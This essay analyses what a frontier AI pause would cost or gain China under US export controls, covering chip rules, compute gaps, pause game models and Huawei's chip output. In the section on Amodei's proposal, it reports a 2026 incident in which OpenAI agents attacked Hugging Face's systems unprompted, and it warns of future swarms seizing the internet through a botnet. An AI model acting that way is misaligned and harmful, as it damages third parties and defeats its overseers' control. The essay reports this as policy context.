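# What a frontier AI pause would cost China, and what it could gain, under US export controls

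## Pauses, export controls and China's position

A frontier AI pause is an agreed limit on training AI models more capable than today's best. People have publicly debated the idea since at least 2023, mostly as something that American companies or the American government might do. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several leading US laboratories called for slower progress. A limit meant to last would eventually need China's agreement, because Chinese laboratories are the closest competitors. China's best models are behind the best American ones, and since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the chips used to train such models. What China would give up by joining a pause, and what it might get in return, depends on what the pause forbids and what China expects to happen without one.

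### Training, inference and compute

Developers train a large AI model with software that processes enormous quantities of text, images or practice tasks and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the results improve. Inference means running the trained model, whether to answer one question or to drive an agent that works for hours. Unlike a training run, inference continues for as long as people use the model, and its cost grows with the number of users.

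Training and inference overlap. In reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training, the model attempts a task many times, and the software then strengthens whatever led to the better attempts. Those attempts are inference, so a good part of the chip time counted as training is spent on inference. AI agents that write code and run experiments for the next model also use inference. A treaty that limited training but not inference would have to specify how to classify such work.

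Both activities need compute, or computing power, which in practice means access to advanced AI chips. Better algorithms also matter because they reduce the computing power needed. If a new method reaches the same result with half the operations, the same chips can do twice as much. Researchers therefore use the term "effective compute" for computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Export controls restrict access to chips but have little direct effect on algorithms.

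### Four kinds of pause

The word "pause" covers at least four different agreements, and they would treat a follower very differently.

| Kind | What it limits | What a follower could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Nobody, leader or follower, starts a new large training run | Use the models it already has and build more chips, but not train its way up to the leader |
| Ceiling | Nobody trains beyond a fixed level | Train up to that level and draw even |
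| Rate limit | Capability may grow, but only so fast | Keep its distance if the limit binds both sides equally; catch up if it binds only the leader |
| Hardware cap | Chips, data centres or electricity for AI | Train freely on the hardware it is allowed, and gain from better algorithms |

A halt to frontier development would affect the United States in much the same way as a ceiling set at the level of today's best American model, because American laboratories would have to stop where they are under either. Chinese laboratories would be bound by a halt from the first day, but a ceiling would not restrict them until they reached it. If the limit were on hardware instead, equal caps for both countries would favour China, which has fewer chips, while caps in proportion to present stocks would preserve the American advantage.

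A halt, ceiling or rate limit may also be a training-only pause, which does not restrict chip making, data-centre building or the use of existing models. Most of the 2026 proposals are of this kind, and they call a rate limit "pacing". *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, defines pacing as deliberately running frontier research and development below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that laboratories spend on it, while companies continue to deploy AI.

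### US export controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls and enforces them, mainly through licences. A company must apply for a licence to send a listed item to a listed destination, and BIS can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. The government can therefore tighten or loosen the controls easily, and it has done both.

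In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make advanced chips. The rule covered chips that exceeded both a threshold for processing performance and a threshold for the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. It blocked sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the standard chips for training large models. Chips that exceeded only one threshold were still allowed, so Nvidia brought out the A800 and H800, which had the same processing performance but exchanged data more slowly. Chinese companies bought them legally for about a year.

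BIS tightened the rule in October 2023. It dropped the connection test and judged chips by their total processing performance (operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) and by their performance per unit of chip area. The new rule covered the A800 and H800, as well as shipments to dozens of other countries from which chips might be re-exported to China. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip and that Chinese chip designers also need.

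The export controls still left two gaps. First, Nvidia designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, whose modest processing power and fast memory made it better suited to inference than to training. Second, the rules restricted where chips went but did much less to restrict who used them, so a Chinese company that could not import an H100 could rent time on one in a data centre in Malaysia.

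In its last weeks, the Biden administration tried to deal with third countries through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a tiered worldwide licensing system and new controls on the trained parameters of some AI models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, companies then could not tell which parts of the abandoned rule still counted as guidance.

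In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, which stopped sales. It reversed itself in July, saying it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese authorities then discouraged their own companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's rated processing performance, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. In principle, this allowed much of what the 2022 and 2023 rules had blocked.

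The US government cleared roughly ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, or some 750,000 in all, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In July 2026 a US trade official said very few had arrived in China and Hong Kong, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking the shipments. Since the obstacle by then was on the Chinese side, access to American chips may not be a straightforward reward for joining a pause.

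The most recent step is an interim final rule that BIS released in mid-November 2026, days before Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) announced it as a rule written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council, and gave its purpose as preventing companies from getting around the existing restrictions by remote computing in third countries. As Morrison Foerster set out, it has several parts:

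- A supplier needs a licence, anywhere in the world, to provide advanced chips that it knows will go into a data centre serving "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, in one data centre or across several that work as a unit. An H200 rates at about 15,800, so the line falls at roughly 760 of them, a small cluster by the standards of frontier training.
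- Data centres that already sold compute above the threshold to such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, which takes them to mid-February 2027.
- Advanced chips now need a licence to enter, or change hands within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. The requirement does not apply to buyers with a US headquarters or parent, though the exporter has to report those sales.
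- Chip factories outside China have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for an unapproved designer is not meant for data centres. This makes it harder for Chinese designers to have AI chips made abroad.

The rule bans compute rentals for large training runs, but rentals below the threshold remain legal. Its main test also depends on what the supplier knows, so customers can benefit from hiding their ownership. Stopping smuggling depends on enforcement, which has been poor. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) recounts reports that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of supplying Chinese customers with US compute, and had for months delayed adding it to the US trade blacklist. The department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November, after a scandal over the firm's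 links to Nvidia's chief executive. The H200 licences remain in place. The rule also formally removes the Diffusion Rule's controls on model parameters, so it covers chips and data centres but not models.

Nobody can confidently predict how strict US export controls will be in a year. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled middle path is most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House keep the administration from committing to either firm enforcement or a bargain with Beijing. This uncertainty affects any Chinese decision about a pause, because the controls largely determine how China would fare without one.

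### The compute gap and the capability gap

When Americans speak of their "lead" over China, they may mean the compute gap or the capability gap. The compute gap is the ratio of the AI computing power available to US firms to that available to Chinese firms. The capability gap is the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American models in reaching a given level of capability. Export controls affect the compute gap directly and the capability gap only through the compute gap.

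China's lag in compute can differ widely from its lag in model capability, and by most accounts it does. In a paper on competition with China up to 2028, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, says the democracies have a substantial lead in compute but concedes that Chinese laboratories' models are not far behind in intelligence. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment* summarises the company's explanation, which is that Chinese laboratories smuggle in US chips or rent them abroad, and also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They collect those outputs from American models through thousands of fake accounts, according to the company. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account, since Chinese models compete with its own. The account also omits the laboratories' own improvements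 in algorithms, which also let them do more with fewer chips.

Parrack thinks the compute gap is the one that matters. On this view, the American lead in research is a few months and could vanish overnight through theft or distillation, while the lead in compute would take China years to close. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments in parallel. It also lets a country run many more copies of an equally good model, in its economy or its armed forces, so the United States could lose its entire capability lead and still deploy far more AI than China.

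Neither number measures everything people mean by leading. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that one country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A pause on training would limit capability first, and could leave the number of chips and their use in the economy free to grow.

### Amodei's proposal of September 2026

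Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, brought these matters together in a single proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being told to. Amodei wrote that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels would give researchers time to greatly reduce the danger.

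The plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check its safety practices and report incidents; Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law impedes such agreements. Third, the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", with attention to how compliance would be verified. Amodei adds that the steps need not strictly follow this order. He writes that pacing does not mean halting training, so it is a rate limit in the terms used here. In a November 2026 follow-up, quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Amodei called stopping or pausing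 AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

In the September essay, Amodei also argues that American companies should slow down by no more than their lead over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party, since otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead, according to a hostile commentary, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). To protect that lead, he asks the United States not to sell China AI chips or the equipment for making them, to crack down on unauthorised distillation and to improve security at the AI companies. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that he expects these measures to slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Amodei acknowledges in the September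 essay that global pacing will require China's cooperation.

From the American point of view, the two demands fit together. If companies can slow down only by the length of their lead, anything that lengthens the lead also gives them more time for safety work. Rhodium Group describes this as the case for the strictest possible controls, on the reasoning that the United States can slow down only if China does so at the same time. Amodei made a similar point in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, saying that worrying about a race and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed".

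The difficulty lies in the third step. The measures that give the United States room to slow down target China, but a global slowdown needs China's consent. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that the combination is contradictory. I think most negotiators would answer that this goes too far, since governments often build up their strength before they bargain.

The value of a pause to China depends on what Beijing expects. If Chinese leaders believe the controls will hold and the gap will grow, a pause that stops the gap from growing is worth something to them, and tighter controls make it worth more. If they believe their own chip industry will catch up anyway, a pause may take away gains they were about to make. If they expect the controls to continue during the pause, they may see it as an agreement to stay behind, made when the gap is widest.

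The essay's military argument adds to the problem. Amodei warns that Chinese projects with a lead could "militarily dominate democracies". A planner in Beijing who accepted that reasoning would have to fear the same from an American lead, particularly one the United States was trying to widen. Bauschard argues that an overwhelming American advantage could make China think it was running out of time to act, and so give it a reason to act early.

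Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would reverse the order and make the offer before applying pressure. The United States would first pause its own research, partly to show China that it is serious, then negotiate, and try to slow China down only if the talks failed. China would then be roughly as far behind as it is today when it considered the offer. If several years of tighter controls came first and worked as Amodei hopes, it would be much further behind when it considered the same offer.

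## Would a pause fix the gap or let China close it?

Chinese and American opponents of a pause expect it to have opposite effects on China's position. Chinese opponents usually complain that it would keep their country in second place. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a Global Times article, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who thinks American firms want everyone else to slow down because they are finding it harder to stay ahead. American opponents complain that a pause would let China catch up. *Pause For Thought*, an early survey of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists this as the biggest disadvantage of a long pause.

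### Two arguments, two kinds of pause

The Chinese argument runs as follows:

1. China's best models are behind the best American ones.
2. A pause would stop both countries from training better models.
3. Without a pause, China would have narrowed the gap.
4. A pause would therefore keep China behind when it was about to gain ground.

The American argument starts from the same fact:

1. China's best models are behind the best American ones.
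2. A pause would stop American laboratories from moving the frontier.
3. Chinese laboratories would go on improving their models in the meantime.
4. A pause would therefore let China draw level.

Each conclusion follows from its premises, but the Chinese argument assumes a halt to development, while the American one assumes a ceiling on capability. The American argument also holds if only American laboratories pause, since Chinese laboratories would then be free to catch up.

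The Chinese argument also depends on the forecast that the gap would otherwise have closed. The American argument depends on China's ability to keep improving its models after American ones stop. That ability is less certain than it looks if Chinese laboratories make much of their progress by copying American models.

### The cost to China

The cost to China of joining a pause can be written as a sum:

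**Cost = (N − P) + D − S**

- N is the value to China of the position it expects to hold, relative to the United States, without the pause.
- P is the value of the position it expects with the pause.
- D stands for domestic losses, such as slower growth or investment that no longer pays.
- S is the value to China of the reduction in shared danger, meaning accidents or a loss of control that would harm both countries.

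If the result is negative, China gains by joining. Both N and P must cover the pause and the years after it. N is an average over several possible futures, weighted by how likely Chinese leaders think each one is. The table shows how the difference between N and P changes with what those leaders expect, assuming a ceiling at the level of today's best American model.

| What China expects without a pause | Effect of a halt on its position | Effect of a ceiling on its position |
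|---|---|---|
| The gap closes | China loses the ground it would have gained. This is its worst case. | China draws level anyway, perhaps sooner. It loses only the chance to move ahead. |
| The gap holds | Little changes, so the cost comes down to domestic losses minus the reduced danger. | China gains parity for as long as the ceiling lasts. |
| The gap widens | China avoids falling further behind. | China draws level when it would have fallen further behind. This is its best case. |

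Suppose Chinese leaders thought it equally likely that China would draw level or fall 28 months behind. They would expect an average lag of 14 months, so a halt that fixed the lag at that length would neither help nor hurt on average. They might still prefer the halt if they feared falling far behind more than they valued drawing level.

Well-informed people disagree about which row of the table is right. Anthropic describes two possible outcomes for 2028, a commanding lead for the democracies or a China close to the frontier, and thinks US policy on chips and distillation will decide which one happens. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that the gap will stay about the same size, with China three to six months behind. The Chinese experts in Qi's article think the gap is closing. A reply to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, uses Epoch AI's capability index to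 derive a lag of about six months for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The latest measurements cannot settle the disagreement, because a lag of that size is compatible with any of the three futures.

China should also count only the part of the reduction in danger that depends on its own participation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. In the model, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both race. It falls to 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for a year and continues safety research, and to 27 per cent if both pause for a year. The follower's participation in a one-year pause therefore removes only two percentage points. Its participation matters more in a longer pause, because the leader cannot pause alone for more than a year without being overtaken. If both pause for two years, the risk falls to 7 per cent.

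These percentages depend on assumptions, including a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if the leader develops AI at full speed with no rival. Another assumption is that the danger ends for everyone when the first country reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the other country's programme remains dangerous after that, the risk under the two-year mutual pause is 79 per cent. A Chinese government that expected the danger to continue would want an agreement that also made both countries' later development safer.

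### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that China's largest training run has one eighth of the effective compute of the largest American run. Chinese laboratories double the hardware in their largest run every year, and algorithms become three times as efficient every year. China's effective compute per run then grows sixfold a year, and it reaches a ceiling at today's American level after

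**ln 8 / ln 6 = 2.08 / 1.79 = 1.16 years, or about 14 months.**

Even without a pause, China would reach today's American level in 14 months. But if American effective compute also grew sixfold a year, the United States would still be eight times ahead by then. A ceiling would hold the American level fixed while China caught up, whereas a halt would keep China at one eighth of that level for as long as the halt lasted.

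Algorithmic progress alone would bring China to the ceiling sooner than hardware growth alone. If export controls stopped the hardware in China's largest run from growing, better algorithms would bring China to the ceiling in about 23 months (ln 8 / ln 3 years). If the hardware kept growing but algorithms didn't improve, it would take three years.

Gan's model gives a reason to expect slower algorithmic progress under a ceiling. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower approaches a leader that has stopped. If the follower's own research speed stays constant, the time to catch up is

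**T = ln(1 + u) / δ**

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. A follower that owes about four fifths of its progress to diffusion needs roughly twice its original lag to catch up. Gan's main scenario, which also allows for growing compute, has a follower six months behind that takes 12 months. The same doubling would turn the 14 months of the example into 28. Gan inferred the four-fifths share from an assumed lag and an assumed catch-up time, so it shows how the mechanism works but is not evidence of how much Chinese laboratories copy.

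The United States could pull ahead once the pause ends. Suppose both countries are at the ceiling at that point and have equally good algorithms. If the pause restricted only training, both will have kept adding chips. With five times China's hardware for its largest run, the United States can immediately train a model with five times the effective compute. If China's effective compute grows sixfold a year, it needs ln 5 / ln 6 years, or about 11 months, to match that model. With a hardware ratio of 15, it needs about 18 months. Both ratios are within Rhodium Group's projections for total compute in 2030, which range from 3 to 17.

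China thus starts 14 months behind and draws level under the ceiling. Once the first new American runs finish, it falls 11 months behind if the hardware ratio is 5, slightly better than before the pause, or 18 months behind if the ratio is 15. Under these assumptions, a halt leads to the same gaps after the restart, because the size of the new runs depends on the chips and algorithms available then. The choice between a halt and a ceiling therefore affects China's position only during the pause. If joining a pause lowered the ratio at the restart from 15 to 5, China would be seven months closer to the frontier.

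The ratio in the example compares the largest runs, and it can differ from the ratio of national compute totals. *Why America Wins* puts Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15 per cent, OpenAI's at 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek's at barely 1 per cent. It concludes that China could catch up or take the lead if it concentrated its compute better than the United States does. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also treats China's ability to centralise compute as the key question. If China put three times as large a share of its chips into one project as the United States did, a 15-to-1 US lead in national compute would shrink to 5 to 1 between the largest runs.

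### Recursive self-improvement and the side with less compute

In the example so far, algorithms improve equally fast in both countries. Recursive self-improvement could change that. Once AI systems do most of the research, the number of researchers depends on the number of chips available to run them. The country with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments, find better algorithms sooner, and use them to build better AI researchers. The capability gap could then keep growing even if the compute gap stayed the same size.

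Research speeds up less than proportionally as chips are added, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. That is close to the square-root rule in Gan's model, where four times the research compute doubles the speed. Under this rule, American research would be 2.2 times as fast as Chinese research with 5 times the hardware, and 3.9 times as fast with 15 times the hardware.

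The restart then looks much worse for China. Again as an illustration, if Chinese algorithms become three times as efficient in the first year after the pause, American algorithms, improving 2.2 times as fast, become about 12 times as efficient. With the hardware advantage, the American lead in effective compute reaches about 19 times, or about 350 times with a hardware ratio of 15. At China's old growth rate, closing those gaps would take 20 and 39 months, up from 11 and 18 months at the restart. The calculation leaves out copying, which would narrow the gaps, and assumes that research continues at the same speed after the easier discoveries have run out.

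The same lag in months could also matter more as progress accelerates. In Gan's scenario, AI progress at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The first half of that advance takes about 15 months and the second half about 3, so a country that stayed six months behind would still be in the first half when the leader finished.

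If Chinese leaders find this convincing, they will value China's position without a pause less, and even a halt that leaves China in second place may look attractive. Rhodium Group considers the fundamental question in the export control debate to be whether full recursive self-improvement gives the leader a decisive advantage or takes effect gradually. If it takes effect gradually, China has much less to fear from waiting. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a future in which AI adds 1 to 5 per cent to annual economic growth by 2030. AI would then spread everywhere long before differences in growth gave any country a decisive advantage, and how widely each country adopted it would matter more than who owned the chips.

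China's policy so far fits the gradual view. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, describes China's strategy as accepting a lag of one to two years, using smuggled chips and copied technology to keep the lag from growing to four or five, and putting AI into robots, drones and missile targeting sooner than the United States does. The essay concludes that the Chinese do not really believe in recursive self-improvement, because otherwise a lag of one or two years would alarm them. That inference is weak, because a country that could not buy enough chips might follow the same strategy whatever its leaders believed.

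Both sides of the debate may be partly right. Rhodium Group describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. It says laboratories have used AI for years to write code and optimise chip operations, while development with no human involvement is not yet possible but may be close. The gap could therefore change slowly at first and then quickly. In that case, China's reason to join a pause would be strongest late, when the United States would have more to lose from one.

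### Relative gains

Realists in international relations theory hold that states judge an agreement partly by who gains more from it, because no authority stands above states to protect them and each guards its position relative to the others. Joseph Grieco defended this view in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). Lieshout quotes his conclusion that a state will refuse to cooperate if it believes its partners are likely to gain more, even when it would gain a great deal itself. China might therefore turn down a halt that made both countries much safer if the halt also secured the American lead. The United States might turn down a ceiling if it expected China to gain more from it.

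If both governments cared only about the gap and expected the same future, no pause could appeal to both, because any gain for China would be a loss for the United States. Such governments would both welcome a pause if China expected the gap to widen without one and the United States expected it to close. But in public statements in 2026, Chinese experts say that China is catching up, while Amodei expects tighter controls to widen the American lead. If both sides believe what they say in public, each thinks it would give up future gains by pausing, and only a shared fear of the technology could persuade them to agree.

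Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less among several. With several competitors, a state that refuses a useful agreement with one of them may fall behind the others. Frontier AI is close to the two-state case, so China has few other competitors to worry about if it refuses a pause.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, linked states' concern about relative gains to the constraints they face rather than to a fixed preference for being ahead. China's concern would then depend on what the United States could do with its lead. If Washington could use it to disable Chinese weapons or dictate terms, second place would be dangerous. If it brought mainly commercial success, China could accept second place in exchange for safety. Grieco objected in Grieco, Powell and Snidal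 (1993) that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist case and that Powell's model left out other reasons for states to care about relative gains.

### Commitment problems

An agreement can benefit both sides and still fail because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it. James Fearon described how this problem can cause preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and conflicts over issues that affect future bargaining power. *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) identifies a common mechanism in all three, in which a large and rapid shift in power can lead to war.

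Powell (2006) explains in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a weak but rising state would like to buy off its stronger rival by promising it a good share of future benefits. But once the rising state is strong, it has a reason to break the promise. The rival foresees this and uses its strength while it still has it.

Under a ceiling, China is the rising state. It might promise to accept inspections and further limits once it caught up, but American officials would have to ask why it would then keep that promise. They might prefer to tighten export controls while they had the advantage. If the gap widens without a pause, the United States is the rising state. It might promise to share the benefits of AI or not to use its lead against China, but Beijing would have the same reason for doubt. The early Chinese action that Bauschard fears could be a move against Taiwan or an attempt to disrupt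 the American AI effort, according to a 2025 FP Analytics report. A pause that stopped the shift in power would remove part of the pressure to act early.

A training-only halt freezes the gap between the two countries' declared models, but chips continue to accumulate. Gan calculates that if the follower secretly resumed training at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. If it resumed after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader therefore has to discover a violation and respond.

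China would face the same problem if the United States broke the agreement. Gan's main example assumes the follower has 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader. With five or fifteen times as many chips, American laboratories might turn a secret training run into a decisive lead much faster. Ma's remark to Qi that companies all want others to slow down "while they keep running" suggests at least some Chinese analysts already expect American firms to cheat.

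### Formal models of AI races

Most later models of AI races start from *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, each competitor can go faster by taking less care over safety, and whoever finishes first determines the risk for everyone. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, credit it with showing that competition and knowledge of a rival's progress can lead competitors to neglect safety. In their own model, too, the temptation to do so is greatest when the competitors are nearly level. A ceiling would bring China and the United States to parity just before the race restarted, so although it would reduce the danger during the pause, it might make the race afterwards more dangerous.

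Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, a campaigner for a ban on superintelligence, let a frontrunner and a laggard each choose between racing and pausing. In their main case, the winner takes everything, and a country that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A catastrophe costs C, measured in units of the value of winning safely. For a laggard to keep to a pause that the frontrunner is also keeping, C must be at least

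**(W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1**

where W is the advantage of winning, s is the chance that a winner who raced avoids catastrophe, B is the boost from racing against a rival that has paused, and P is the frontrunner's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If the frontrunner has a four-in-five chance and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the laggard has to consider a catastrophe about 3.1 times as bad as winning is good. The frontrunner's threshold is close to zero. A frontrunner may thus be willing to pause when the laggard still sees its best chance in racing.

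In this model, the laggard always prefers both countries pausing to both racing, because its chance of winning is the same and a catastrophe is less likely. But if it doesn't fear a catastrophe enough, it would most like to race while the frontrunner pauses. This fits the idea, which Roussel and colleagues attribute to a 2025 paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, that the main obstacle to restraint is a lack of trust. On this view, getting China to sign a pause agreement would be easier than getting it to comply.

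The agreement in Gan's paper has a similar structure. In the baseline example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country and a mutual race 1.0. Lower catastrophe risk accounts for 0.9 of the 1.5 difference, and saved development costs for 0.6. A country that secretly broke out of the pause without drawing a response would get 3.2. Each country will pay no more for monitoring than it gains from the pause, but deterring a breakout takes more monitoring as the time to respond shrinks. With Gan's chosen values, cooperation remains possible for just under 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

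The agreement ends sooner if the follower is weaker. In Gan's baseline, each country has half the control over the future if they race. If the follower's share is 45 per cent, cooperation lasts about 11 months, and if it is 40 per cent, about 3 months. The pause preserves these shares, so a follower with a small share gains less from keeping the agreement and is more tempted to break it. In the example, a pause also saves money. If it instead slowed China's growth or left its data centres idle, those losses would reduce the 1.5 that sustains the agreement.

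Both models assume China's relative position is the same with or without a pause, which is the case in the middle row of the table, so they don't cover the case that worries the Chinese commentators, in which a pause prevents progress that China was about to make.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that have no agreement with each other, and think the results may also apply to the United States and China. Safety research steadily raises a safety threshold, and while the better of the two firms' models is above it, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, the leader goes a certain distance beyond the threshold, then stops until either safety research or its rival catches up, while the follower races until it is level with the leader. At intermediate risk, either pattern is possible.

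The high-risk pattern helps a follower as much as a ceiling would, without requiring concessions. If Beijing expected American laboratories to stop out of self-interest, it would have little reason to sign a halt. But both firms in the model have the same top speed. With too few chips, China might be unable to advance even as fast as the safety threshold, and then it would never catch up. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities before deploying them, because a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

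## Chinese AI chips during a halt on training

A training-only pause would leave chip factories running, so China could use the time to build the hardware it lacks, but the United States would keep building too. Because American chips have become harder to buy, smuggle or rent, whether China gained or lost ground would depend mainly on its own factories. Huawei, the company behind the Ascend chips, is the largest Chinese producer, and most detailed estimates are about it.

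### How China makes an AI chip

An AI chip combines one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of fast memory in a single package. Huawei designs its own AI chips but relies on other companies for most of the manufacturing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, examined each stage of production and concluded that Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

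Huawei has to design its chips around what manufacturers can supply. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Many of these dies reportedly came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, and Epoch AI says Huawei had bought TSMC wafers through a shell company. The 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, depends much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, and Huawei shrank its dies to about 400 square millimetres. Huawei also split the chip into two versions. The 950PR uses slower memory that is in better supply, and suits the stage of inference when a model reads its input. The 950DT uses the scarce fast memory, which matters more when the model writes its answer.

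SMIC's main handicap is lithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon. Export controls keep the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet machines, so it prints fine patterns in several passes, which slows production and adds cost and risk. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

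Huawei made its dies smaller to raise yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random with density D, the share of dies of area A that work is roughly e^(−DA), so large dies fail much more often. In Epoch AI's example, if 70 per cent of phone chips of 137 square millimetres work, only 12 per cent of dies of 800 square millimetres would. At the same defect density, about 18 per cent of the 910C's dies would work and about 35 per cent of the 950's, so the smaller design would roughly double the usable share of each wafer. The 70 per cent is an assumption, not a measurement of SMIC's yield.

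High-bandwidth memory is currently the tightest limit on Chinese AI chip production. Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks before the December 2024 export controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smugglers and Chinese memory makers, chiefly CXMT. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise production of this memory from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028.

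China is stronger in packaging, because its companies have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. Huawei plans to quadruple performance per chip by late 2028, although SMIC's next process will add only about 20 per cent to transistor density. Most of the gain therefore has to come from bigger dies or more dies in each package, and a single fault can ruin the whole package. Huawei also plans to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines this requires, but the first Ascend chip to use LogicFolding isn't due until 2030. Nvidia is expected to introduce stacked logic in 2028, on a much finer process.

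The last obstacle is software. Programmers use Nvidia's CUDA software to get the most out of its chips, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. When the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. The shortage of American chips still gives Chinese laboratories a reason to keep trying, and Huawei learns what to fix from every large job they run on Ascend chips.

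### Output in 2026

Epoch AI measures output in H100-equivalents. It divides the combined rated processing speed of all the chips produced by the speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022.

| Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents produced | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed per chip at low precision | 2 petaflops (Ascend 950) | 13.5 petaflops (B300) |
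| Memory bandwidth per chip | 4 terabytes a second (950DT) | 8 terabytes a second (B300) |

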